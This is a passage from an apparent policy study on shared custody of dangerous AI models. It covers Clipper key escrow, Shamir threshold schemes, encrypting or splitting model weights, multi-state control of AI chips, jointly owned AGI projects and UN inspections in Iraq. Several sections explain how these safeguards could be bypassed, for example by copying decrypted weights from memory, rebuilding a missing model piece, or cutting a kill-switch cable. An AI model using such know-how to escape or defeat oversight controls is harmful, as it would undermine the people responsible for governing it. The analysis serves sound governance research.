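| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
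| NIST's part, chosen at random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Treasury's part (exclusive-or of the two rows above) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Applying exclusive-or to the two parts, 0110 and 1101, gives back the key, 1011.

A thief who stole only the Treasury's part would learn nothing about the key. NIST's part could be any of 16 numbers, each producing a different unit key, so all 16 keys would still be equally likely. Cutting the key in half would be much less safe, because a thief with the first two bits would have only four keys left to try. For an 80-bit key, a thief with one of the exclusive-or parts would still have 2⁸⁰ keys to try, while a thief with half the key would have 2⁴⁰, about a trillion times fewer.

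This protection works only while the parts are separate, and every Clipper key was whole at least once, when a computer created it. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives the most detailed description of how the keys were created. Denning had reviewed the system for the government and Smid managed the programme at NIST, so their account is not independent.

An officer from each holder had to be in the secure room where a contractor programmed the chips. If either stepped out, everybody had to leave. Both holders supplied random numbers on sealed disks, and their officers typed in more characters. One workstation then generated the unit key and its two parts, encrypted the parts, and wrote them to separate disks for the officers to take back to their safes.

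The standard said each holder should generate its part independently, but the same computer produced both. NIST conceded in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that two-party control was not part of the chip's original design and that it would rely on administrative rules instead. The National Research Council noted the resulting fear that somebody could secretly keep a master list of keys and never need to ask the holders.

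The two parts of the key were also recombined during a wiretap. A chip's unit key never changed, so an agency that kept a copy could decode that phone's calls for as long as the owner used the phone. The government planned to make the decoding computers delete keys automatically when the legal authority for the wiretap expired, but had not added this feature by early 1996.

### Two holders with the same boss

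The main institutional failure was that the two "independent" key holders both answered to the president. The National Research Council warned that corruption at the top of government could spread down to both, and recalled that presidential staff had previously tried to use the tax authorities against political enemies. Those authorities are part of the Treasury, which held half of each key. The Treasury could also conduct some wiretaps itself, so its own investigators might want the complete keys.

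The Justice Department had even more roles. It sponsored the system, approved the rules for releasing keys, and was responsible for checking that everyone followed them. The FBI, part of the department, was the first user. The two agencies holding the keys checked that a request had the right certifications, but they had no say in whether the wiretap was justified.

The rules also had little force. They set no penalties for officials who broke them, and adding penalties would have taken an act of Congress. They also stated that a breach would not give a defendant grounds to have the evidence thrown out.

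Splitting a key between two holders protects it much better if they decide independently. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of wrongly giving up its part. If the two decisions are unrelated, the chance that both do so is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if there is a 1% chance that a shared superior orders both to hand over their parts, and they obey, the chance is at least one in 100. The second holder adds almost no protection against the superior, and adding more holders, as some schemes do, would not help if they all had the same boss.

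There were real arguments for having government agencies hold the keys. The government could fund them quickly, they could respond fast to a kidnapping, and voters could replace a government that abused the keys. Private holders might cut corners, and criminals might infiltrate them or even start their own. A company that kept its own keys might warn executives who were under investigation. Even so, Vice President Al Gore accepted in July 1994 that a new system would have to allow private holders.

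The courts could also have held one part of each key. Judges already had to approve most wiretaps, and holding a part would have given them a way to enforce their decisions. The National Research Council objected that judges might then have to rule on misconduct within their own branch. That seems a smaller problem than presidential pressure on the key holders, since a president can't dismiss a judge for refusing to hand over a key. After *Slaughter*, which let the president dismiss the heads of most supposedly independent agencies, at least one holder would probably have to be outside the executive branch.

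### A secret cipher and a flaw

The chip also had technical problems that better key holders would not have fixed. The NSA designed its cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified. NIST said the secrecy was necessary because anyone who knew the cipher could build devices that used it but had no spare keys. The government let a few outside experts with security clearances examine Skipjack, and they found no shortcut for breaking it, though they had limited time and resources.

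Outsiders had to trust that the chip was secure. Buyers could not check it for a hidden weakness, or even test whether the chip in their phone used the Skipjack cipher. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998. Academic cryptographers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. So the secrecy does not seem to have hidden a back door, but it lost the government a lot of trust.

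In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user of a related device could send a false access field and still get the strong encryption. Denning and Smid answered that his method was too slow for live phone calls and that production devices would have safeguards against it. The flaw threatened the government's access to calls, which was its whole reason for building the system, but did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers.

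### Why few people bought it

NIST received 298 comments on the proposed standard from companies and individuals, and nearly all the comments were hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the comments were not a representative sample of public opinion. But the market's response turned out to be similarly negative.

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its secure telephone devices, in four models. Only two of the models contained a Clipper chip, and the one that relied on Clipper alone went mainly to the US government. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Even if every device sold had contained the chip, the running cost would have been more than $1,000 a year per device.

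Foreign customers worried about American spying were unlikely to buy a phone whose decryption keys were held in Washington, and putting one part of each key in an American court would not have reassured them much. Americans had alternatives too, including PGP, a free program for encrypting email that had been available since 1991. Software companies complained that a special chip was more expensive than software and harder to fix.

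Officials knew that careful criminals would avoid Clipper phones. They hoped the phones would become so common that careless criminals would use them without thinking, as some do with ordinary phones. But this required a mass market, which the chip never had.

Poor sales were probably enough to end Clipper. Independent key holders would have answered one serious objection, but they would not have made the cipher public or given foreigners a reason to buy the chip. The holders' lack of independence would have mattered much more if the chip had succeeded, because the two agencies would then have together held the keys to millions of phones.

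### The later argument over stored keys

NIST formally withdrew the standard in October 2015. By then officials were again asking for access, this time to encrypted smartphones and messages. Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and colleagues (2015), a group of 15 security experts that included Blaze, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* that any store of keys becomes a target for criminals and foreign spies. Many modern messaging systems create temporary keys and delete them after use so that someone who breaks in later can't read old messages, and keeping spare keys would undo that protection. The group also asked how an American company that gave the US government access could refuse the same demand from the Chinese government.

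The National Research Council had made part of this argument in 1996, when it called a small number of key holders a "big, fat target". It added that a few well-funded holders might protect their keys better than many poorly funded ones. Splitting keys makes theft harder because a thief has to break into two places, but calls are still less secure than they would be with no spare keys.

Officials have not accepted that safe access is impossible. James Comey, then the FBI's director, told senators in July 2015 that he was not sure the technology companies had really tried. In 2017, Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, pointed out that companies already keep extremely valuable keys safe, such as those they use to approve software updates.

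That is a fair point, but a company uses its update keys rarely and under its own control, while keys for police access would have to be available at short notice for requests from many agencies. Wiretapping systems have already attracted spies. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and copied some information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

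The argument applies only partly to AI. A messaging service can delete its keys, but a developer has to keep a model's weights to run it, so attackers have a target whether or not anyone oversees the developer. Giving an overseer a second copy of the weights would create another target, while giving it part of the key to the developer's encrypted copy would add much less risk.

### Clipper on the capture test

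Clipper had mixed results on the capture test. Once the key parts were in separate safes, the split was a strong defence against a thief or a corrupt employee at one agency, but a very weak one against a president or attorney general who wanted to listen to an opponent. The closest thing to taking an AI's weights was keeping a phone's unit key after a wiretap ended, which was still too easy in 1996. Key holders in the executive branch might also have warned colleagues who were under investigation. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the keys, but too few phones were in use to show much about how well the safeguards would have worked.

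Because the government was not trying to hold back a dangerous product, the nearest equivalent to the release test is whether Clipper kept people from using strong encryption that investigators could not unlock even with a court order. It did not, because anyone could buy or download other encryption. Forcing private users to adopt Clipper would have required a new law, and the administration had said it would not propose one.

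## Shared custody of model weights and of the hardware that runs them

Decoding a Clipper call required both agencies' parts of the key, so investigators could not have decoded it if either agency had lost its part or refused to hand it over. A threshold scheme can work even when some parts are missing. It divides a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it. Several proposals would use this idea to put a dangerous AI model in the joint custody of governments, courts or companies, none of which could run it alone.

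### Shamir's method

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because two points determine a line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, here 5, and calculates points on the line 7 + 5x. The sums wrap around at 11, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 12 becomes 1 and 17 becomes 6.

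| Point | Who gets it | Sum | Value after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | Nobody (this is the secret) | 7 | 7 |
| x = 1 | A court | 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 |
| x = 2 | An auditor | 7 + 10 = 17 | 6 |
| x = 3 | A ministry | 7 + 15 = 22 | 0 |

The court and the auditor can find the secret together. The line rises by 5 between their two points, so going back one step from the court's 1 gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on this clock. The auditor alone learns nothing about the secret, because its 6 fits every possible secret from 0 to 10, each with a different slope.

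If the rule requires three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real schemes wrap around at a very large prime number instead of 11. The dealer briefly knows the whole secret, as the Clipper workstation did, but newer methods let the holders create their shares together without a dealer.

The cryptography for shared custody is mature. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, protects a backup of the master key for the domain name system with a threshold scheme. Seven volunteers from different countries hold the shares, and any five of them can restore the backup.

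### How many holders should have to agree

Assume a key has five holders. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt enough to approve an improper use, and a 10% chance of obstructing a proper one. If they decide independently, three or more of the five are corrupt with probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086.

The same sum for other rules gives this table:

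| Holders who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of a blocked proper use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.00046 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00046 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

A single holder would misuse the key with probability 0.1 and block a proper use with probability 0.1. The 3-of-5 rule makes each of these failures almost 12 times less likely. Requiring all five holders makes misuse extremely unlikely, but at least one holder would block about two in every five proper uses. When a mistake can't be undone, as with releasing weights, a 4-of-5 rule may be worth the extra blocked uses.

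As with Clipper, all of this depends on the holders being independent. If one government controls all five, the chance of misuse goes back to 0.1 under every rule in the table. Under the 3-of-5 rule, controlling three has the same effect. Even controlling two raises the chance from 0.0086 to about 0.028, because the government then needs only one accomplice.

People who hold shares can still collude even if they report to different bosses. A share is a number, so three officials could pool copies of theirs without leaving a trace. Keeping each share in a tamper-resistant device that logs every use would make this harder, but the officials could still agree to approve something improper and lie about the reason.

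Shared custody can also cause delays. During a cyberattack, a defender may need a restricted model within the hour, when three of the five holders' offices may be closed. The holders could approve some emergency uses in advance. Making a model easier to stop than to start also helps. If it needs fresh approval from four of the five holders every week, any two can stop it by doing nothing, and the rules could let a single holder suspend it for a day while the others are woken up.

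### Encrypting the weights

The simplest application to AI is to encrypt the weights file and split only the key, which is a few dozen characters long. The encrypted file is then useless to a thief, and the holders can keep copies anywhere.

Running the model exposes its weights. An ordinary processor can't calculate with encrypted weights, so once three holders have supplied their shares, a computer rebuilds the key and loads the decrypted weights into its memory. Whoever controls that computer can copy the weights and no longer needs the holders' permission to use them. An agency could similarly have kept a phone's Clipper key after the wiretap ended.

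One remedy is to rebuild the key only inside an enclave, the sealed environment already used in AI testing trials. That works as long as the chip maker is honest and nobody breaks into the hardware.

Another approach is to compute without decrypting the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate with shares of the weights that they never combine. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) put the computing overhead at more than 1,000 times for the first method and more than 24 times for the second, which also requires the parties to exchange a lot of data. At those rates, an answer that normally takes a minute would take over 16 hours with homomorphic encryption. Both techniques have improved since 2018, but they still need far more computation than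 ordinary methods.

Copies made before custody begins are harder to deal with. A developer that encrypts the weights in front of witnesses may still have an unencrypted copy on a backup drive. To rule that out, custody would have to begin before training, on hardware that never outputs readable weights.

Encryption under a shared key is therefore best for a model that nobody is running. For example, a developer could encrypt a model it has decided to withhold, and an overseer could encrypt a copy kept as evidence after an accident. This method doesn't help with open-weight models.

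### Cutting the model into pieces

Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed giving each party a different piece of a model, so that every use requires everyone's consent. An AI model calculates in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. If an auditor holds the first layer and the developer holds the rest, the auditor has to process every request before the developer's layers can do anything. Either party can end the arrangement by switching off its computer. The auditor also sees every request, which would suit an overseer but not a user who needs secrecy, such as a spy agency.

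The danger is that one party could rebuild the missing piece. To measure how hard this is, Martic and colleagues trained several models, replaced one layer (or block of layers) at a time with random numbers, and retrained the model until it performed as well as before. They assumed the attacker had all the original training data or the original game environment. The table shows how much retraining the most efficient method needed, as a share of the original training. The range depends on which piece was missing.

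| Model | Task | Cost of full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying photographs | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | Classifying photographs | 34–36% |
| A3C | 44 Atari games | 11–66% |
| Rainbow | 54 Atari games | 70–71% |
| IMPALA | 28 tasks in a 3D game world | 39–51% |

The effort needed to replace the missing piece of Rainbow fell to 39–52% when the attacker also had stored records of the trained model's play. The size of the missing piece made little difference. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 parameters and one of its later layers has nearly 17 million, but the figure was about 40% for each.

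Martic and colleagues thought that 40% might be prohibitive for a model that takes months or years to train. It might be prohibitive for a criminal, but a government that wanted a billion-dollar model would probably be willing to pay $400 million for it.

An attacker may not need full performance either. With its first layer missing, ResNet50 got nine tenths of the way back to full performance with about 2% of the training originally needed to reach that level. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers tried only a few retraining methods and expected that much faster ones exist.

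The experiments used small models that are now very old. Later research on open language models gives another reason for doubt. Researchers deleted up to about half the layers of some models and, after light retraining, lost little performance on question-answering tests. A party that lacked only a few layers of such a model might still be able to recover most of its performance.

The idea has had little follow-up. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found relatively little work on splitting models for shared control, and noted that a similar method, SplitNN, is mainly meant to keep data private. It called for further proofs of concept and described shared control through enclaves as hypothetical at the time.

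Splitting the model also requires every party to take part, so with five parties the risk of obstruction is as high as under the 5-of-5 rule. Overlapping pieces would reduce that risk. If a model were cut into pieces A, B and C, and three holders received AB, BC and CA, any two of them could run it. But each holder would start with two thirds of the model, which makes the rest easier to rebuild. A piece of a model always reveals something about the model, unlike a Shamir share, which reveals nothing about the key.

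### Chips that several governments control

The parties could control the chips instead of guarding the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes how this might work. A tamper-proof case would enclose each AI chip together with a second processor, which would monitor everything that went in or out of the chip. The processor could encrypt the chip's output, sign statements about what the chip had done, and stop the chip from running anything that broke a set of rules. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

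The owner of a chip or a group of states could set the rules. If a group of states set them, the chip would accept new rules only with signatures from enough of those states. It could also require an update every three months or so and stop working without one.

A chip could encrypt a model's weights before they left the case, so that only certain other approved chips could decrypt them. This would fix the main weakness of encrypted weights. Shared custody could start on the first day of training, and the data centre's operator would never have a readable copy. A developer could even give a foreign government permanent, private use of a model on that government's own chips without letting it copy the model or remove the safeguards. That would answer the complaint from Paris, after the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, that others can shut off the infrastructure they control.

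The rules could also require several states to approve any large new training run, which would help with the release test.

An important limitation for hacking models, which Petrie and colleagues point out, is that a chip cannot detect whether someone using it to search for software flaws means to repair or exploit them. So the signatories could control who runs a model and with which safeguards, but an approved agency could still use it against its own targets and keep the flaws it found secret.

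They also admit that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that no state could use the rules for its own political ends. A milder design would only verify what chips had done. It would give governments no new power to coerce anyone, but it would not stop a dangerous model.

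It is also hard to prevent a group of signatories from giving itself more power later. David Dalrymple originally proposed building permanent limits on future rules into the chips, such as a ban on reporting the user's activity to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues conclude that early versions probably couldn't do this, because nobody can yet define terms like "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to check. The second part of their study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. Three of five states could therefore vote to lower the threshold to two signatures, unless the design required more signatures for that kind of change.

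The scheme would also not cover ordinary chips already in use, which could keep running open-weight models and any weights copied before it began. A state with its own chip factories could gradually leave by making unrestricted chips. Petrie and colleagues built a simple game-theoretic model of when leaving would be worthwhile. In their model, states stay in if a defector would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, if everyone puts the risk of catastrophe in such a race at 10% or more, and if winning would be less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. Leaders would have to estimate these numbers themselves, and would probably disagree about all three.

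In April 2025 the system was still a proposal. Some of its parts existed, such as the encryption and attestation features of current chips, but there was no enclosure that could withstand a determined government. The report estimated that the work would take several years. It suggested starting with seals, cameras and existing network hardware, which would give weaker protection but could be ready much sooner.

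### One signature for every machine

A group that can approve individual chips can also withhold approval from individual customers, which is how rationing can lead to capture. Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposes a way to prevent this in *d/acc*. He starts from the worry that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

Under his proposal, every industrial AI chip would need three signatures a week to keep running, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signed message, which might state only the week, would work in every chip in the world because it would not name any particular machine. The signatories could therefore authorise all the machines or none of them.

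They could still try to cheat by secretly sending the message to a favoured army while everyone else's chips stopped working. Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Anyone could then copy the signatures, so the army would have no advantage.

With the order of June 2026, the Commerce Department stopped one company's models, and it later chose which organisations got Mythos 5 back. Under an all-or-none rule, by contrast, an official with a grudge against one company could shut down its systems only by also shutting down those of its competitors and the government.

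But the rule is useless against a single dangerous model, because stopping that model would also stop every hospital and bank that relies on the same kind of chip. Buterin intends it for an extreme emergency, when the world would cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to gain time. He calls it a stopgap, because a calculation that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

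Requiring all three signatures also gives each body a veto, which it could threaten to use to get something it wanted. If each body has a 10% chance of refusing without good reason, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Requiring only two of the three would cut that risk to about 3% but raise the risk of wrongly keeping the machines on from 0.1% to about 3%. Under either rule, armies would have to accept chips that foreigners could turn off, and the American memorandum NSPM-11 points in the opposite direction.

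The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs of a long essay. The signatures would be easy to produce, but the proposal would need tamper-resistant chips, much as the more flexible scheme does, and random inspections to catch machines without these chips.

### Owning the project together

Several countries could also jointly own the developer. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes as its model Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

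The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted allies and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The founding countries set the organisation up quickly by signing interim agreements and leaving some disagreements to settle in permanent agreements later. They signed the interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that committed the United States to the project. The network covered the globe by 1969.

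Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. On 14 kinds of important decision it also needed 12.5% from other members, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. Lowering the requirement after a delay is a sensible answer to deadlock, although 60 days is much too long for an emergency. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

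Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative sequel, proposes that nine founding countries hire one or more companies to build AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Important decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

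So the United States could block anything but could not release a model alone. If all the founders agreed, their 67% would be just enough to outvote everyone else, which may not appeal to the countries that Forethought hopes will join later.

If technically feasible, the project would also use a threshold scheme, encrypting the weights and distributing parts to the nine founders so that six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. With the same 10% assumptions as before, the chance of misuse would be about 0.00006 and the chance of obstruction about 0.008. These figures are far too optimistic, because the nine are close allies and several depend on American troops for their defence. The five that belong to the Five Eyes alliance already share intelligence and would need only one more country to reach six.

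### If the host country seizes the building

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States. An American president who wanted sole control could send soldiers to the data centres and ignore the votes. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* notes that a government can forcibly take over a company that is becoming too powerful, but that nothing equivalent restrains a project the government itself leads. Other countries would have to restrain such a project.

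Forethought anticipates this and would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, the chance that at least one would do so wrongly is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, on the earlier assumptions. Requiring several leaders to agree would give the host more time to act. In a milder version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

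A remote switch also needs a connection, and soldiers could cut the cable before anyone pressed the button. Chips that stop unless they receive a fresh signature would be safer, because cutting the cable would turn them off. But the host could still try to break into the cases before the current signature expired. If the project ran on ordinary chips, the host could read the weights in memory and copy them.

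The founders would have two other defences. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, so the allies could keep running the model themselves if they had working copies there. The host would then have a rival instead of a monopoly, though each extra site also gives thieves another place to attack. The allies could also threaten to stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines, including those from the Dutch company ASML, which the most advanced chip factories need. This threat would lose much of its power once the data centres were full, because the chips already installed would keep working.

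A purely national project would have even fewer outside restraints. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the US government could run such a project more safely, without arguing for or against it. A board of technical experts would have to approve each model by a supermajority before the main training run, after it, before staff could use the model, and before the model got access to any new systems or data. At each point, the technical teams would have to present evidence that going further was safe. Congress would give the board its legal authority.

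Stopping a training run would be much easier than continuing it. Any member of the technical staff could halt it at once through a single designated colleague. They might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt. This handles emergencies well because nobody has to assemble a majority first.

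These safeguards would do a lot to prevent carelessness but much less to prevent misuse by the president. The board's votes would be legally required but not technically enforced, so staff who obeyed an unlawful order could continue training without them. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the board's members as well. Hastings-Woodhouse lists "internal power grabs" among the crises the project should plan for, and also wants it to develop chips with built-in rules. Such chips would help against a power grab if they needed the board's signatures to keep running, because the votes would then be technically enforced. But some of the signatures would have to come from people the president could not replace, such as judges or an allied government.

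The two plans also conflict over security. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centre from outside networks, which rules out a remote shutdown device, while Forethought relies on foreign leaders being able to shut the computers down. Chips that need regular signatures might satisfy both plans, since couriers could bring signed messages into a disconnected building each week.

### What could be built now

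| Design | How far it has got | Release test | Capture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted under a shared key | The cryptography is in everyday use. No frontier developer is publicly known to share such a key with outside overseers. | Fair for a model in storage, weak once it is running | Good against theft from storage, poor against the operator |
| A model split into pieces | Researchers tested it on small models in 2018. | Fair, since any party can refuse to run it | Weak against a government that can afford to rebuild a piece |
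| Chips with rules that several states control | A design that draws on features of existing chips | Potentially good for new models, but not for open-weight ones | Good against taking the weights, weaker against misuse by approved users |
| One weekly signature for all chips | A short proposal | Poor for a single model, useful for a general halt | Very good against favouritism, but each signatory has a veto |
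| A jointly owned project | Intelsat worked for satellites. The AI version is a draft treaty. | Good if members stop training elsewhere | Depends on whether the host can seize the hardware |

A small threshold scheme could be useful long before any treaty. For example, it could control the key for a logging enclave for military use of a model, which would receive the key only while recording every use. NSPM-11 rules out leaving the key with the developer alone, and if the Pentagon alone held it, an official could switch off the log.

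A 2-of-3 rule avoids both problems. The Pentagon, the developer and a federal court would each hold a share of the key. The Pentagon could get the court's help if the developer refused, or the developer's if the court was slow. If the key were renewed every few months, well before it expired, the Pentagon would not have to ask for permission in the middle of a battle. The machines would still be in the Pentagon's own buildings, so the Pentagon would have to let somebody from outside in to check them.

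## International inspection, from Iraq in the 1990s to proposals for AI

Chips with built-in rules and logging enclaves still need outside inspectors to check on site that nobody has tampered with the machines. Governments have decades of experience with such visits, because the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons depend on them. The most intrusive inspections took place in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They uncovered much that Iraq had hidden, and the United States also used them for its own eavesdropping.

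### What UN inspectors found in Iraq

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and its work on nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declarations and oversee the destruction of banned weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would handle the nuclear programme. The Council would lift its main sanctions only when Iraq had finished disarming.

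UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, question officials, take samples abroad for analysis and fly over Iraq in their own aircraft. Iraq misled them from the start. According to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology, Iraq's first declaration listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme. The UN's *UNSCOM MAIN ACHIEVEMENTS* records that the inspectors later uncovered an offensive biological programme and work on VX, an extremely toxic nerve agent.

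The inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme partly by comparing its imports with its civilian needs. Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and its hospitals could have used only a small fraction of that. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. It did not admit putting them into weapons until after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, defected the next month. It had made some of the agents at Al-Hakam, a plant it had passed off as an animal-feed factory.

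According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, UNSCOM and the IAEA destroyed or oversaw the destruction of the Al-Hakam biological weapons plant, more than 38,500 chemical munitions and 760 tons of chemical agents. Inspectors probably got rid of more Iraqi weapons than the bombing did.

### Borrowed staff and hidden antennas

UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by their own governments. It had no intelligence service, so it relied on governments for intelligence as well. In an interview with Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who ran UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, said about 40 states had helped. He described an American spy plane photographing about 100 heavy trucks that had fled into the desert ahead of an inspection. When UNSCOM asked Iraq about the trucks, Iraq denied there had been any.

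As Iraq got better at concealment, UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the units responsible for it. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners that could pick up the units' radios and mobile phones. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks, and British experts helped decipher the recordings.

The United States then installed listening equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request. It gave Butler and his American deputy the intercepts that concerned banned weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. It reportedly used the rest to help choose targets when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998. Officials replied that Iraq was to blame, because the same security services guarded both the weapons and Saddam Hussein's regime.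 That may well be true, but it also means nobody could have separated the two kinds of information before collecting them.

A second operation was much harder to defend. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that they had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. As Springer explains in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about it. A White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

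Butler told Scoblic that he had approved some help from intelligence agencies, refused other offers, and reduced the total in 1998. He could not rule out that somebody had added an extra circuit without his knowledge. He did know that members of his staff were passing reports to their home governments, which he said did not include the United States. The leaks came from staff who worked for both the inspectorate and their own governments, so the problem was not limited to one powerful member.

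Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998 and banned routine monitoring in October, so the scandal did not end them. The inspectors left just before the December bombing. But Russia, France and China already wanted to lift the sanctions, and the scandal made UNSCOM very hard to revive. UN inspectors did not return to look for chemical or biological weapons for almost four years.

### What UNMOVIC changed

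In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC kept UNSCOM's right to go anywhere without notice. Its chairman's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) mostly changed whom the staff worked for.

- Most staff became UN employees. The UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them.
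- The chairman could accept free experts from a government only in special circumstances.
- Only those who needed to know would learn the time and place of an inspection.

Intelligence agencies could still offer UNMOVIC information, but could not expect any in return. A small share of Iraq's oil sales funded the commission (UNMOVIC, 2002), so it didn't depend on contributions from the governments most eager to use it.

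These changes had drawbacks. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, taking years of experience with them. Hiring from as many countries as possible also makes it harder to hire on skill alone. A one-way flow of information gives intelligence agencies less reason to share what they know, and UNSCOM had needed their help to get past Iraq's concealment.

Iraq did not let UNMOVIC in until November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. In less than four months its inspectors made 731 visits to 411 sites. They found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned weapons programmes, though they did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003, and their search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. UNMOVIC had been more accurate than the invading countries'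 intelligence agencies. Its findings were more trustworthy because it was independent, but that independence gave it no power to stop a determined government from acting before the findings were ready.

### Managed access at chemical plants

Iraq had little choice about accepting inspections because it had lost a war. Countries that join an inspection treaty voluntarily want to keep their commercial and military secrets, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best-developed rules for protecting them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs its own inspectors, who routinely visit plants that governments have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The suspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member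 Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

During such a visit, the host can use managed access, which means hiding things unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty lists several ways to do this, and most have a plausible equivalent for AI.

| At a chemical site | In an AI data centre |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and cover equipment | Keep the model's weights encrypted |
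| Log off the computers | Let inspectors read a sealed monitoring device but not the operator's screens |
| Test samples only for the presence of banned chemicals | Run a program that reports only whether a training run broke the limit |
| Let inspectors choose some of the buildings | Let inspectors choose some of the chips |
| Admit a single inspector to the most sensitive area | Let a single inspector see the developer's code |

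If the host covers an object, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors about it in another way. Otherwise, a host could hide banned equipment by putting a sheet over it.

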